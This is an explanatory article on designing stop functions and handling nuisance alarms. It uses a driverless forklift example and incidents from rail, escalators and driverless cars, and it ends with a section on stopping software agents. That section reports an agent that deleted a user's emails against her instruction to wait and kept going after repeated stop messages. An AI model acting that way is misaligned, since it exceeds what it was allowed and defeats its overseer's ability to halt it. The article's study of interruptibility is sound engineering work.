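# Designing kill switches against blanket bypass, and muting nuisance alarms without muting safety signals

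## What a stop, an alarm, a mute and a bypass are

A kill switch is a means of halting a machine or computer system quickly, before it does harm or further harm. Examples include the red button on a factory press and the command an administrator uses to cut a program off from its accounts. Lawmakers have recently taken up the idea for artificial intelligence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's article on halting machines, lists a duty in the EU's AI Act to make high-risk systems interruptible through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", a Korean provision for "emergency shutdown", and a US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" hides most of the difficulty because it suggests a part that one can simply add.

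A machine usually has several stops and several alarms, and people can turn each of them off in more than one way. Whether anyone is still protected depends on which ones they turned off. Safety engineers have separate terms for these cases, but several of the terms mean different things in aviation, machine building and the process industries.

### A forklift with two kinds of stop

A driverless forklift in a warehouse, for example, carries pallets from a wrapping machine to the racks, in aisles where people also work. The truck has a red button on its side and, near the floor, a laser scanner that sweeps a beam across the space ahead and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. When something enters the outer zone of the scanner's field, the truck slows down and an alarm goes to a supervisor, who watches several trucks on a screen. When something enters the inner zone, the truck stops.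 But loose ends of plastic wrap hang from the pallets, flutter in front of the scanner and repeatedly stop the truck when nobody is near it.

The warehouse is fictional, but its equipment is ordinary. *Industrial trucks* (2023), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for driverless forklifts, calls this kind of scanner a "virtual bumper" and allows it to have one or more detection zones. An object in a zone can make the truck stop or change its speed or path.

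The red button starts an **emergency stop**, which a person triggers with one deliberate action. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard on emergency stops, requires that this function work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. The scanner starts a **protective stop**, which a sensor or control logic triggers automatically. A forklift has more than one protective stop. *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the American National Standards Institute's summary of the forklift standard, mentions a stop that acts when the truck exceeds its rated speed, and brakes that engage automatically when the truck loses power or control of its steering.

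A stop should bring the machine into a **safe state**, the condition in which it can do no further harm. This often means standing still with the power off, but a forklift that stops with a pallet in the air still has to hold it up. ISO's emergency-stop standard gives the example of magnetic chucks (clamps that hold a workpiece), which may have to stay on after someone presses the button. A driverless car that stops on a railway crossing is not in a safe state either.

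The **stop path** is everything between the trigger and the removal of the machine's power or authority to act. In ISO (2015), a standard on safety-related control systems, such a chain begins where the signal arises, for instance at the cam and roller of a position switch. It ends at the output of the parts that control the power, for instance the main contacts of a contactor (a heavy-duty relay). The newer edition, ISO (2023), keeps both end points. On the forklift, the path runs from the scanner through its wiring and a safety controller to the contactor that feeds the drive motor, and to the brake. If the contactor's contacts weld together, a working scanner may no longer be able to stop the truck.

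The same terms fit a **software agent**, an AI model joined to a program that lets it use tools, accounts and networks. An agent has no motor, so its stop path ends where it loses its authority to act, for example at a server that refuses its credentials. There may be many such places, and Perez warns that a stop at one may leave the activity running at another. An agent can also pause before a step and show an **approval prompt**, which asks a person to allow or refuse the step. The prompt is similar to an alarm, except that the step is already on hold until someone answers.

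### One event in four layers

Suppose that a worker steps out from between two racks, some way ahead of the truck.

The first layer is detection. The beam reflects off the worker's legs, and the controller registers an object in the outer zone. The second is the **alarm**, a signal that calls for a timely response from a person. Here it is a tone and a red icon on the supervisor's screen. The third is the human response, in which the supervisor checks the camera picture, then calls out over a loudspeaker or stops the truck. The fourth is the protective stop. If the worker enters the inner zone, the controller cuts the drive and the brake engages, regardless of what the supervisor does.

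The protective stop needs the detection layer but not the two middle layers. Quieting an alarm therefore removes no automatic protection, provided that the designers kept the branch to the supervisor's screen separate from the branch to the brake.

Only some messages on a screen are alarms. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US aviation regulator for the makers of large aircraft, sorts what it calls alerts by urgency. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response from the crew. A caution requires immediate awareness and a less urgent response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a response later. Status information needs no response and does not count as an alert. The forklift's battery level is status information for most of the day.

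### False alarms and nuisance alarms

The same FAA guidance separates two kinds of needless alarm that people in a warehouse would probably treat as one. A false alert is an incorrect or spurious alert caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system "functioning as designed" but is inappropriate or unnecessary for the particular condition. For machines in general, a **false alarm** is an alarm for a condition that is not present, and a **nuisance alarm** is one that works as designed but needs no response in the circumstances.

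The wrap causes a nuisance alarm. The scanner has correctly measured a real object in the zone, but a moment later the wrap falls back against the pallet and the truck moves off by itself. ISO's forklift standard calls this automatic restart, meaning that the truck resumes without outside input once the condition that stopped it has cleared. By the time the supervisor looks up, there is nothing to do. If the scanner's receiver were failing and reported an object in an empty aisle, the supervisor would get a false alarm instead.

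The line between false and nuisance alarms can blur. If the wrap triggers the message "person in path", the message is untrue and one could fairly call the alarm false. Under the FAA's wording it is a nuisance alert, because nothing in the system failed. Sorting alarms by cause seems more useful, because the cause points to the remedy. A false alarm calls for a repair, but repairing the scanner won't help with the wrap. Someone has to change the wrapping, the detection logic or the rule for when the system notifies the supervisor. If the wrap snags on the truck and stays in front of the scanner, the same signal is a proper alarm, because the truck stays stuck until somebody cuts the wrap away.

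Both causes can also stop the truck. A protective stop when there is no hazard is a **spurious stop**, whether a broken receiver or a strip of plastic triggered it.

### Silencing, suppression and bypass

The supervisor has several ways to get some peace, and they reach into different layers.

**Silencing** turns off an alarm's sound or notification but leaves its display and the protective stop active. The tone stops, but the icon stays red and the truck still brakes for the worker. A human response is less certain because it now depends on somebody looking at the screen.

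**Suppression** keeps an alarm from being presented, whether or not detection and logging continue. The warehouse might set a rule that objects in the outer zone raise no alarm while the truck is beside the wrapping machine. This removes the second layer, the alarm, and also the third, because the supervisor cannot respond to an alarm that never appears. The fourth layer, the stop, still works only if the scanner keeps running. If a technician suppresses the alarm by switching the scanner off, the technician also bypasses the stop, because the scanner is its only source of signals.

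Aviation terms can be confusing here because the FAA uses "inhibit" for preventing an alert from appearing, which is suppression in the sense above. It uses "suppress" for cancelling the attention-getting part of an alert that has already appeared, which is close to silencing.

A **bypass** is a deliberate change that leaves a protective function unable to act. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is the final draft of a standard on interlocks, devices that keep a machine from running while a guard is open. It uses the related term "defeat" for bypasses that a designer could reasonably foresee, and lists screws, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire among the readily available objects that can be used. A bypass can also be done openly. For example, a technician may have to move a truck whose scanner is awaiting a spare part. The truck then needs a **compensating measure**, a temporary protection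 that replaces the bypassed one. The technician could close the aisle to everyone else, or drive at walking pace with a colleague beside the red button.

Where the bypass sits in the stop path decides how much else goes with it:

| Action | Detection | Alarm | Supervisor's response | Protective stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing | on | display on, sound off | depends on someone looking | on |
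| Suppression | on or off | off | none | on only while detection is on |
| Bypass between controller and brake | on | on | possible | off |
| Bypass at the scanner | off | off | none | off |

With a bypass between controller and brake, the supervisor's screen looks normal and the alarm still sounds, while the truck drives on.

### Two meanings of muting

In machine safety, muting pauses the protection itself, whereas in everyday speech muting an alarm only silences it. ISO's 2015 control-systems standard defines muting as the "temporary automatic suspension" of a safety function by the safety-related part of the control system.

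Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, compares muting in factories to muting in old radios, which suppressed the static between stations during a search. It is needed when material has to pass through a light barrier, a curtain of beams that stops the machine when anything interrupts it. If the exit of the wrapping machine had one, every finished pallet would trip it, so the controller would suspend the barrier while a pallet went through and restore it afterwards. The barrier must still stop the machine when a person walks in, so muting begins only after at least two independent signals arrive in the right order or with the right timing. The safety manual for an ABB industrial controller, which reproduces the requirements of an international standard for such sensors, adds that conflicting signals must not produce muting, and that muting must not begin once the barrier has switched its outputs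 off.

**Automatic muting** is a clearer name for the control system's own brief suspension of a protective function under defined conditions. People can easily misunderstand "muting" on its own. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, an informal list of terms for process plants, gives it as a synonym for bypass, along with "override", "disable" and "inhibit". A technician told to "mute the scanner" might turn down a loudspeaker or suspend the stop.

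### The two ways a stop fails

A stop can fail to act when someone needs it, and it can act when nobody needs it.

Engineers measure the first failure by the **probability of failure on demand**, the chance that a protective function does not act when it is needed. A "demand" is any event that calls for the function, such as the worker in the inner zone. ABB's glossary defines the average figure as the probability that the equipment will be in a failed state when a demand arrives. A bypass raises the probability of failure to 1 for as long as it lasts, however reliable the function's parts are.

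Standards treat the second failure as less serious. The international standard for electronic safety systems, as Schneider Electric reproduces it, classifies a fault that triggers a safety function spuriously as a "safe failure". ISO's control-systems standard reserves "dangerous failure" for faults that could leave the safety system hazardous or unable to function, and excludes faults that affect only the availability of the process. On any single occasion these labels are mostly right, because a truck that stops for no reason is unlikely to hurt anyone. But a sudden halt can do harm, and Perez notes that an unwarranted press of an escalator's stop button can injure riders. Neither label covers the wrap, because no component has failed.

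The labels don't cover how people behave after the fortieth needless stop. The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to a crew's workload, lower its confidence in the system and affect its reaction to a real alert, which it may ignore. This is guidance to designers, not a measurement, but the forklift example shows how it can happen. The supervisor stops looking at the red icon, so the third layer no longer works, although nobody has touched a switch. Then somebody with a delivery to get out disables the fourth because of the needless stops, and the forklift's stop no longer acts at all.

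Suppose the truck's service menu offers a setting called "disable safety", and someone chooses it to keep the truck from stopping for plastic wrap. A scanner that only measures distance cannot tell wrap from a worker's leg, so the truck no longer stops for people either. The setting also switches off the overspeed stop and the pressure-sensitive bumper, which stops the truck on contact, though neither was part of the problem. It applies at every speed and in every aisle, not just near the wrapping machine. It has no end time, and the next shift may not know about it.

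That is a **blanket bypass**, a bypass that disables many protective functions at once, or disables one function with no limit of time or circumstance. A setting that switched off only the scanner, and left it off until somebody remembered to turn it back on, would also be a blanket bypass.

ISO's emergency-stop standard forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards, so a working red button does not justify the setting. The button protects people only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, and a worker with his back to the truck can do neither.

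## Designing the stop of a physical machine

Designing a stop starts with the safe state, the condition the machine should end up in. Before choosing brakes, relays and buttons, a forklift's designer needs to know what the truck may be carrying and how high, whether it may be on a ramp, and what it could block by standing still. Even a very reliable stop path doesn't help if it leaves the truck in a dangerous place or posture.

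### When standing still is not safe

Cutting the power is enough to safely stop a forklift on a level floor with its forks down. In a chemical plant, however, reactors hold material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and Perez explains that cutting the power without regard to that state can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Engineers therefore fix the order of the shutdown steps in advance. They might stop the feed, keep the cooling running until the reaction has died down, and only then switch off the pumps.

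A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. When someone cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. The designer can make it crouch before the power goes off, but crouching needs the same motors, sensors and balance software as walking, and a fault in one of those may be the reason for the stop. Laboratories often hang such robots from an overhead line during tests. Elsewhere, the designer has to assume that the robot may fall and keep people farther away than its height.

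A driverless car can cut its motor almost anywhere, but some places are bad for stopping. When a power cut in December 2025 put out the traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and held up traffic. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but when many wait at once for the same reason, they can block an ambulance.

The opposite failure had happened in the same city on 2 October 2023. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began to pull over to the kerb to clear the road, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless taxis that month, as Perez notes.

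The safe state of a machine depends on what triggered the stop, so a designer can't choose one for every case. A car with a failing sensor can sensibly pull over. After a collision, pulling over is dangerous because someone may be under the car where its sensors can't see. If the car has hit a person, it should probably stand still until somebody has looked underneath.

A machine also has to stay stopped. Perez recounts how, on 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil for the night on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply their air. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled down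 into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

For the forklift, this suggests a safe state that needs no power. A spring applies the brake, and an electromagnet holds it off while the truck drives. A valve that closes when its current fails traps the oil in the lifting cylinder, so a raised pallet stays up. Lowering it automatically would be worse, because someone may be standing underneath. Where the truck stops is harder to deal with, since it may block a fire door. The route planner can reduce that risk by keeping the truck out of the doorway until the space beyond is free.

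### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power, according to Schneider Electric. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators, meaning the motors and other parts that move the machine. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop because only friction and any mechanical brake slow the machine. A category 1 stop is controlled and keeps the power on until the drive has brought the machine to rest, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power available. The US standard NFPA 79 has the same three categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

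| Category | Power to the motor | On the forklift | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off at once | the spring brake grips immediately | a hard stop may throw the pallet off the forks |
| 1 | on during braking, then off | the motor slows the truck evenly, then the brake holds it | braking relies on a drive that may be faulty |
| 2 | stays on | the truck waits under motor control | a fault can set it moving again |

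Makers of motor drives build these stops into their products under other names. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches Safe Torque Off (STO) to category 0 and SS1-t, a timed version of Safe Stop 1, to category 1. The name Safe Torque Off can mislead, because the function prevents the motor from turning the wheels but does not brake them. A truck on a ramp would roll away without a separate brake.

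The timed stop also has a weakness, because it cuts the torque a fixed time after braking begins, whether or not the truck has slowed down. Suppose a loaded truck needs two seconds to brake from 1.5 m/s and the designer sets the timer to two seconds. If a fault keeps the motor driving the truck at that speed, the truck travels three metres before the timer cuts the torque. Some drives also compare the actual speed with the expected speed during braking and cut the torque as soon as the truck fails to slow down, which shortens the distance considerably.

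ISO's 2015 emergency-stop standard allows categories 0 and 1, with the choice based on a risk assessment of the machine. It rules out category 2 because the machine would keep its power. Control Design assigns emergency stops to category 1, which is narrower than the standard but suits a machine with a lot of momentum, because the motor can slow it faster than friction can. For a small conveyor that halts almost at once when the power goes, category 0 works as well and needs fewer parts.

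The quickest stop is not always the safest. Perez cites a 1989 newspaper report that escalators in Washington's metro had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 m). An emergency stop takes effect immediately and can throw riders off their feet. The forklift carries no riders, but a sudden stop can make it lose a pallet, so category 1 with a monitored slowdown seems the better choice. The spring brake must still act if the slowdown fails.

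### How far the truck travels before it stops

Even a well-chosen stop can come too late. The distance the truck needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the reaction time and a is the rate at which it slows down. The reaction time runs from the moment something enters the scanner's field to the moment the brakes start to act, so it includes the delays in the scanner, the controller and the brake. During that time the truck travels on at full speed, which gives the first term. The second term is the braking distance.

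Take a truck at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, with a reaction time of 0.2 s. Empty, it brakes at 1.5 m/s²:

d = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m

Now it picks up a load that doubles its total mass. The same braking force has twice as much to slow down, so a falls to 0.75 m/s²:

d = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 0.75) = 0.30 + 1.50 = 1.80 m

If the scanner's inner zone, which triggers the protective stop, extends 1.2 m ahead, it protects people only when the truck is empty. With a load, the truck is still moving at about 0.95 m/s when it reaches a worker who was standing at the edge of the zone, even though nothing in the stop path has failed. A technician who tested the truck without a pallet would have seen it stop with 15 cm to spare.

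The designer can lengthen the zone to 1.8 m plus a margin for worn brakes and measuring errors. A longer zone also picks up more plastic wrap and more rack posts on bends, which causes more spurious stops. The truck could instead drive more slowly with a load. At 1.2 m/s the loaded truck needs exactly 1.2 m to stop, which leaves no margin, while at 1.0 m/s it needs about 0.87 m. The designer could also let a load sensor switch between a short zone and a long one. The sensor is then part of the stop path, and the scanner has to fall back on the long zone when the sensor fails.

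The outer zone of the field already helps by slowing the truck down. If the truck has dropped to 1.0 m/s by the time a worker enters the inner zone, 1.2 m is enough to stop it even with a load. But a worker who steps out from between two racks may enter the inner zone directly. To stop for someone who appears half a metre ahead, the loaded truck must be moving at no more than about 0.7 m/s. Where people can step out from behind racks, a lower speed limit will therefore protect them more than a better scanner.

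The formula also assumes that the worker is standing still. The empty truck takes 1.2 s to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.9 m, so the zone would have to be about 3 m long. People who walk towards a truck have usually seen it, so a designer may choose not to allow for this case, but should do so deliberately and record the decision in the risk assessment.

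### What the red button has to do

The emergency stop lets a person act on hazards that a scanner near the floor misses, such as a pallet about to slide off the forks or a sleeve caught on the mast. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, treats the stop as a backup and calls for a button at every position where someone might need it. On the forklift that means at least one on each side, since the truck may be between the person and a button on the other side.

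According to ANSI's summary of the 2015 standard, a machine needs no emergency stop if it is hand-held or hand-operated, or if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The danger of a fall is a bad reason to use the second exception for a walking robot that can stop in a controlled crouch, because the robot can also hurt people while it is upright.

An older edition of the ISO standard, from 2006, calls for a red button on a yellow background where practicable, and for measures against pressing it by accident. Long machines such as conveyors may instead have a wire that people can pull at any point. The wire has to be visible, and someone has to inspect it before resetting the stop. The inspection seems sensible, because whoever resets the stop may be far from the person who pulled the wire.

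The emergency stop overrides every other function of the machine, but even the 1996 edition of the standard (ISO, 1996) made one exception, that the stop must not impair any facilities for releasing trapped people. If the truck has pinned someone against a rack, a spring brake that nobody can release keeps that person pinned. The truck therefore needs a lever or hand pump that releases the brake without restoring power to the motor.

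### The stop path, part by part

Technical obstacles to stopping a machine seem to matter most when the machine is physical. Perez had two language models sort some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which 1,213 remained after screening. Where nothing stopped the harm, vehicles and robots mostly lacked the capacity to be stopped, whereas the gap for deepfakes and fraud was mostly legal. The models judged from published reports, which seldom describe a machine's wiring, so the finding is a rough indication. It is still a reason to check how each part of the path from the trigger to the brake can fail.

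The stop should not depend on the software that steers the truck, which is the least predictable part because it plans routes, recognises pallets and changes with every update. In a common arrangement, the scanner and the red button connect to a separate safety controller, which runs a short program that rarely changes. The driving computer commands the motor, but the motor produces torque only while the safety controller also permits it. A crash or miscalculation in the driving computer can therefore halt the truck, but it cannot keep the truck moving once the safety controller withdraws permission.

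The separation has to cover maintenance as well. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had written it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down, Perez recounts. On the forklift, an update to the driving software should not be able to rewrite the safety controller or the scanner's zones. A technician should have to plug in at the truck, with a separate key, to change either.

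The cable between the button and the safety controller can break, so engineers keep a current flowing through it during normal operation and treat the loss of that current as a command to stop. A cut wire or a loose plug then halts the truck. If pressing the button sent a current instead, the button would look normal but do nothing after a wire was cut. Process plants mostly follow the same rule, and Perez points out that this is industry practice rather than a requirement of their safety standard. The drawback of this design is that vibration in a worn connector can cause spurious stops.

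A strong current can weld a switch's contacts together, so current keeps flowing after somebody presses the button. An ordinary switch may have only a spring to pull the contacts apart. In an emergency-stop button, rigid parts transmit the press directly to the contacts and force them open, even if they are lightly welded. But if the contact block has fallen off the back of the button, the contacts stay closed when somebody presses it. Some makers therefore add another contact that opens when the block comes loose.

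Pressing the stop button can't force apart welded contacts in the contactor that feeds the drive motor, so designers put two contactors in series, and either one can cut the power. They also double the rest of the path. The button has two sets of contacts on two wires, and the safety controller compares them. If one set opens and the other stays closed for more than a moment, the controller stops the truck and blocks a restart.

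Checking the contactors matters as much as having two of them. If one welded shut and nothing checked it, nobody would notice, because the other would still stop the truck. The stop would then depend on the second contactor alone until it welded too. Each contactor therefore has a small extra contact, mechanically linked to its main contacts, that signals to the controller whether they have opened. The controller confirms that both contactors are open before every start.

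A second channel gives little protection against a cause that affects both channels. For example, a pallet can crush the cable and press the two wires together, so current keeps flowing past an open contact. To detect this, many safety controllers send short test pulses down each wire at different times and stop the machine if a pulse appears on the wrong wire. A programming mistake present in both channels is harder to detect, and it limits how much a second channel can reduce the probability of failure on demand.

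The button must latch when pressed, meaning it stays down and keeps the stop in force. Otherwise the person who pressed it would have to stand beside the truck holding it, perhaps while a colleague lay under the forks. A diagram in ISO's 1996 edition shows a person recognizing the need for an emergency stop and initiating it, and somebody later resetting it. Only then can a separate command restart the machinery.

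A reset that also restarted the truck would be dangerous, because the person who twists the stop button free may not be able to see someone on the other side. The designer should put the start control where the operator can see the whole danger zone, or require the operator to walk around the truck before starting it.

The scanner's protective stop doesn't need a latch. The machine can restart automatically because the scanner can confirm that the space is free. A stop triggered by the pressure-sensitive bumper should latch until someone has looked, because a person may be lying against the chassis, too close for the scanner to measure. The Cruise taxi had registered a collision, and a latch on that signal would have kept the car where it was, although the pedestrian would still have been underneath it.

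### A switch in the hand and a stop by radio

Sometimes a technician has to stand inside the area the scanner protects, for example to drive a truck with a damaged scanner out of an aisle. A hand control with a **three-position enabling switch** gives some protection in place of the scanner. The switch permits motion only while the technician holds it in the middle position with a light squeeze. Relaxing the hand or squeezing hard turns it off.

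The switch has a third position because some people let go when frightened and others clench their fist. An older two-position switch permits motion as long as someone grips it, so it stops the truck only when they let go. After a hard squeeze, the three-position switch must also stay off as the hand loosens and the switch passes back through the middle position. The technician has to let go completely before another squeeze can permit motion.

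The switch only permits motion, and a separate control has to command it. The truck should move no faster than a slow walk. The switch protects only the person holding it, so a colleague standing nearby needs their own switch or should leave the area.

The supervisor may also want a stop that works from across the warehouse. A wireless button cannot rely on a steady current, and if it sent a message only when pressed, a flat battery or a steel rack could keep that message from arriving. The handset therefore usually sends a **heartbeat**, a short message repeated several times a second until someone presses the button. The truck stops when the messages cease, whether because someone pressed the button, dropped the handset in water or walked out of range.

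Railways once had a rule with the same logic. Staff clipped small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail as a warning, and a driver whose train set one off had to stop. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, a driver who then received no further signal, for whatever reason, had to treat that as a danger signal.

The waiting time adds to the stopping distance. If the truck starts braking after half a second without a heartbeat, it covers up to 0.75 m more at 1.5 m/s, and the loaded truck needs about 2.55 m in all. A shorter wait reduces that distance but also makes the truck stop whenever the radio link drops out briefly between the racks. The designer should measure the dropouts in the building before choosing the time.

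Each message needs to include the handset's identity and a running number, or the receiver could accept a message from another truck's handset or an old message that arrived late. The part of the handset that reads the button should generate the heartbeat, because if the radio chip generates it alone, it may keep transmitting after the circuit that reads the button has frozen.

A wireless stop handset with no link to a truck looks just like one that works, so somebody may grab the wrong one in an emergency. A light that shows an active link helps, and so does keeping unused handsets in a locked cabinet. The wireless stop shouldn't replace the button on the truck, which works for anyone who can reach it.

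### Who may press

The case for letting anyone press the stop is that it saves time. The person nearest to the hazard usually sees it first and may have no training or password. Perez imagines a connected oven that overheats under the control of a software agent while the only person at home is a child without an account. A mechanical switch on the oven would solve the problem at once.

Easy access to a stop button does not ensure that people will use it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez, drawing on surveillance footage and press accounts, reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two briefly pulled at him and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21. The man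 died ten days later. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), his family and outside experts asked why the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) had taken more than 22 minutes to reach him.

The button's design was not at fault. It was within reach, carried the legally required signs, and worked when the employee pressed it. The riders may not have noticed it, or may have thought it was for staff. After the death, the MBTA ran a campaign to remind riders that they could stop an escalator. In June, the neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) gave more specific advice for Porter station, telling riders to look for the buttons at the top and bottom as they approach, and in an emergency to press the button and then call for help.

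On 31 July the same escalator at Davis caught a woman's clothing, and she fell. This time a fellow rider pressed the button, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman had a hand injury. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) adds that the rider had been just ahead of her.

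The campaign may have made the difference, but two accidents are too few to tell. People had also learned about the button from news coverage of the first death, and in the second accident someone nearby saw what had happened. Reminding people takes little effort either way. In the warehouse, it would mean showing every driver, cleaner and visitor the red button and telling them that nobody will blame them for pressing it.

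But fear of misuse can discourage operators from drawing attention to a stop button. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it expected pranksters to press them and make riders fall. Perez writes that it ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

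British railways fine passengers who misuse the alarm, and modern carriages also limit what it can do. If a passenger pulls it at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out. This also protects passengers in a real emergency, because a burning train is harder to leave in a tunnel than at a station.

A person who pulls an emergency handle and notices no effect may conclude that it is broken. Perez recounts that when smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. If pulling a handle only sends a request to someone else, who decides whether to stop the machine, the person who pulled it needs an immediate response, at least a light and preferably a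 voice.

Where stopping is itself dangerous, it makes sense to further restrict who can decide to stop. After a refinery fire in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. This lets any employee who notices a leak start the process, while someone who knows the shutdown sequence carries it out.

### Open access or authentication

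Someone has to stand next to a machine to press its red stop button, which limits who can use it. A radio stop lacks this check and can halt many machines at once. Poland's railways use a signal called radio-stop to halt trains in the area from a distance. On 29 August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. Police had already arrested two men, one a serving police officer, over earlier signals. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that another case in the northwest a few nights earlier delayed more than 20 connections.

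People had misused the radio-stop signal for years. A bulletin from ZBS quotes Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which found that the signal had prevented 58 railway accidents from the start of 2012 to mid-2017. In the same period the track operator, PKP PLK, recorded 1,873 unauthorised signals, about 32 for every accident prevented. The auditors said the number grew every year while the company did little beyond recording the cases and trying to find the senders. In 2021 people used radio-stop 706 times, and in 460 cases the authorities could not identify the sender.

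These figures don't show that the railways should have shut the system down. Fifty-eight prevented accidents are a lot, even if some might have ended without a collision anyway. It is less clear how much harm the unauthorised stops did. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that PKP PLK's spokesman said passengers had been in no danger.

Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) took a graver view of another case. It said in *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* that a man who had stopped trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year had risked a large-scale disaster. The company had a reason to reassure passengers, and the agency was announcing an arrest, but both could be right about their own cases, since a halt on open track differs from one on a bridge. The reports mention delays but no injuries.

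PKP PLK first relied on people to limit the damage. Its chief executive explained in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that when a signal came in, the dispatcher contacted the driver to find out whether it had really come from that area, and if it hadn't, the trains moved on within minutes. This order is right because the trains stop before anyone checks the signal. But checking doesn't prevent the next false signal, and staff who find nothing wrong hundreds of times a year may start to check less carefully.

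The lasting remedy is equipment that accepts the signal only from authorised radios. In 2023 the company said it was speeding up the change from analogue to digital devices for this reason, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*. The change is slow, partly because the devices on trains belong to many carriers, which at one point still had to replace 42% of them.

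An open stop is hard to close once thousands of devices depend on it. Poland's Ministry of Infrastructure (2025) told parliament that PKP PLK had been obliged since November 2023 to solve the problem as quickly as possible. A separate digital railway radio network began operating on its first sections in December 2025, and with the sections added in February it was to cover about 1,500 km of line, according to PLK SA's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026).

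Authentication can make a stop fail when someone needs it, by rejecting a genuine command. Authenticating the device instead of the person helps prevent this. A train driver with an authorised radio presses one button without typing anything, because the radio authenticates automatically. A lost or stolen radio is still a risk, so the operator has to be able to withdraw its authorisation.

Anyone should be able to press the stop button on the forklift, since the worst a prankster can do with it is halt one truck for a few minutes. A wireless button that halts the whole fleet should work only from handsets that the warehouse has paired with its trucks, and only people on shift should carry them. The reset should require a key or a code, because a delay there only keeps the truck stopped for longer.

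## Designing the stop of a software agent

A software agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, change a database record or run a command on a computer. It can call them from several machines at once, and stopping it means taking away its ability to call them. Suppose the warehouse with the driverless forklifts also uses an agent that orders plastic wrap, books lorries and answers suppliers' emails. If the agent starts placing the same order over and over, most people would first try telling it to stop.

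### Why a typed "stop" may not work

The program that runs an agent sends its language model the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model replies with text that may include a request for another tool call. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model replies without requesting a tool.

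When someone types "stop", the program adds the word to that text. The model usually ends the task in response, but nothing forces it to, because the word is only more input. The equivalent on the forklift would be connecting the red button to the route planner and relying on the planner to return a route of zero length.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, could not stop an agent by messaging it from her phone. She had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on the user's own computer, and told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, the last in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old emails until she ran to the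 computer and ended it there. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the conversation.

Accounts of the damage differ, though all go back to Yue's own posts. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the agent deleted her entire inbox. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

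Yue had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and her real inbox was so large that the program replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

That explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. The program may have held her messages until the model finished its current run of tool calls, or the model may have received them and kept deleting. A stop that acted on the program would have worked in either case.

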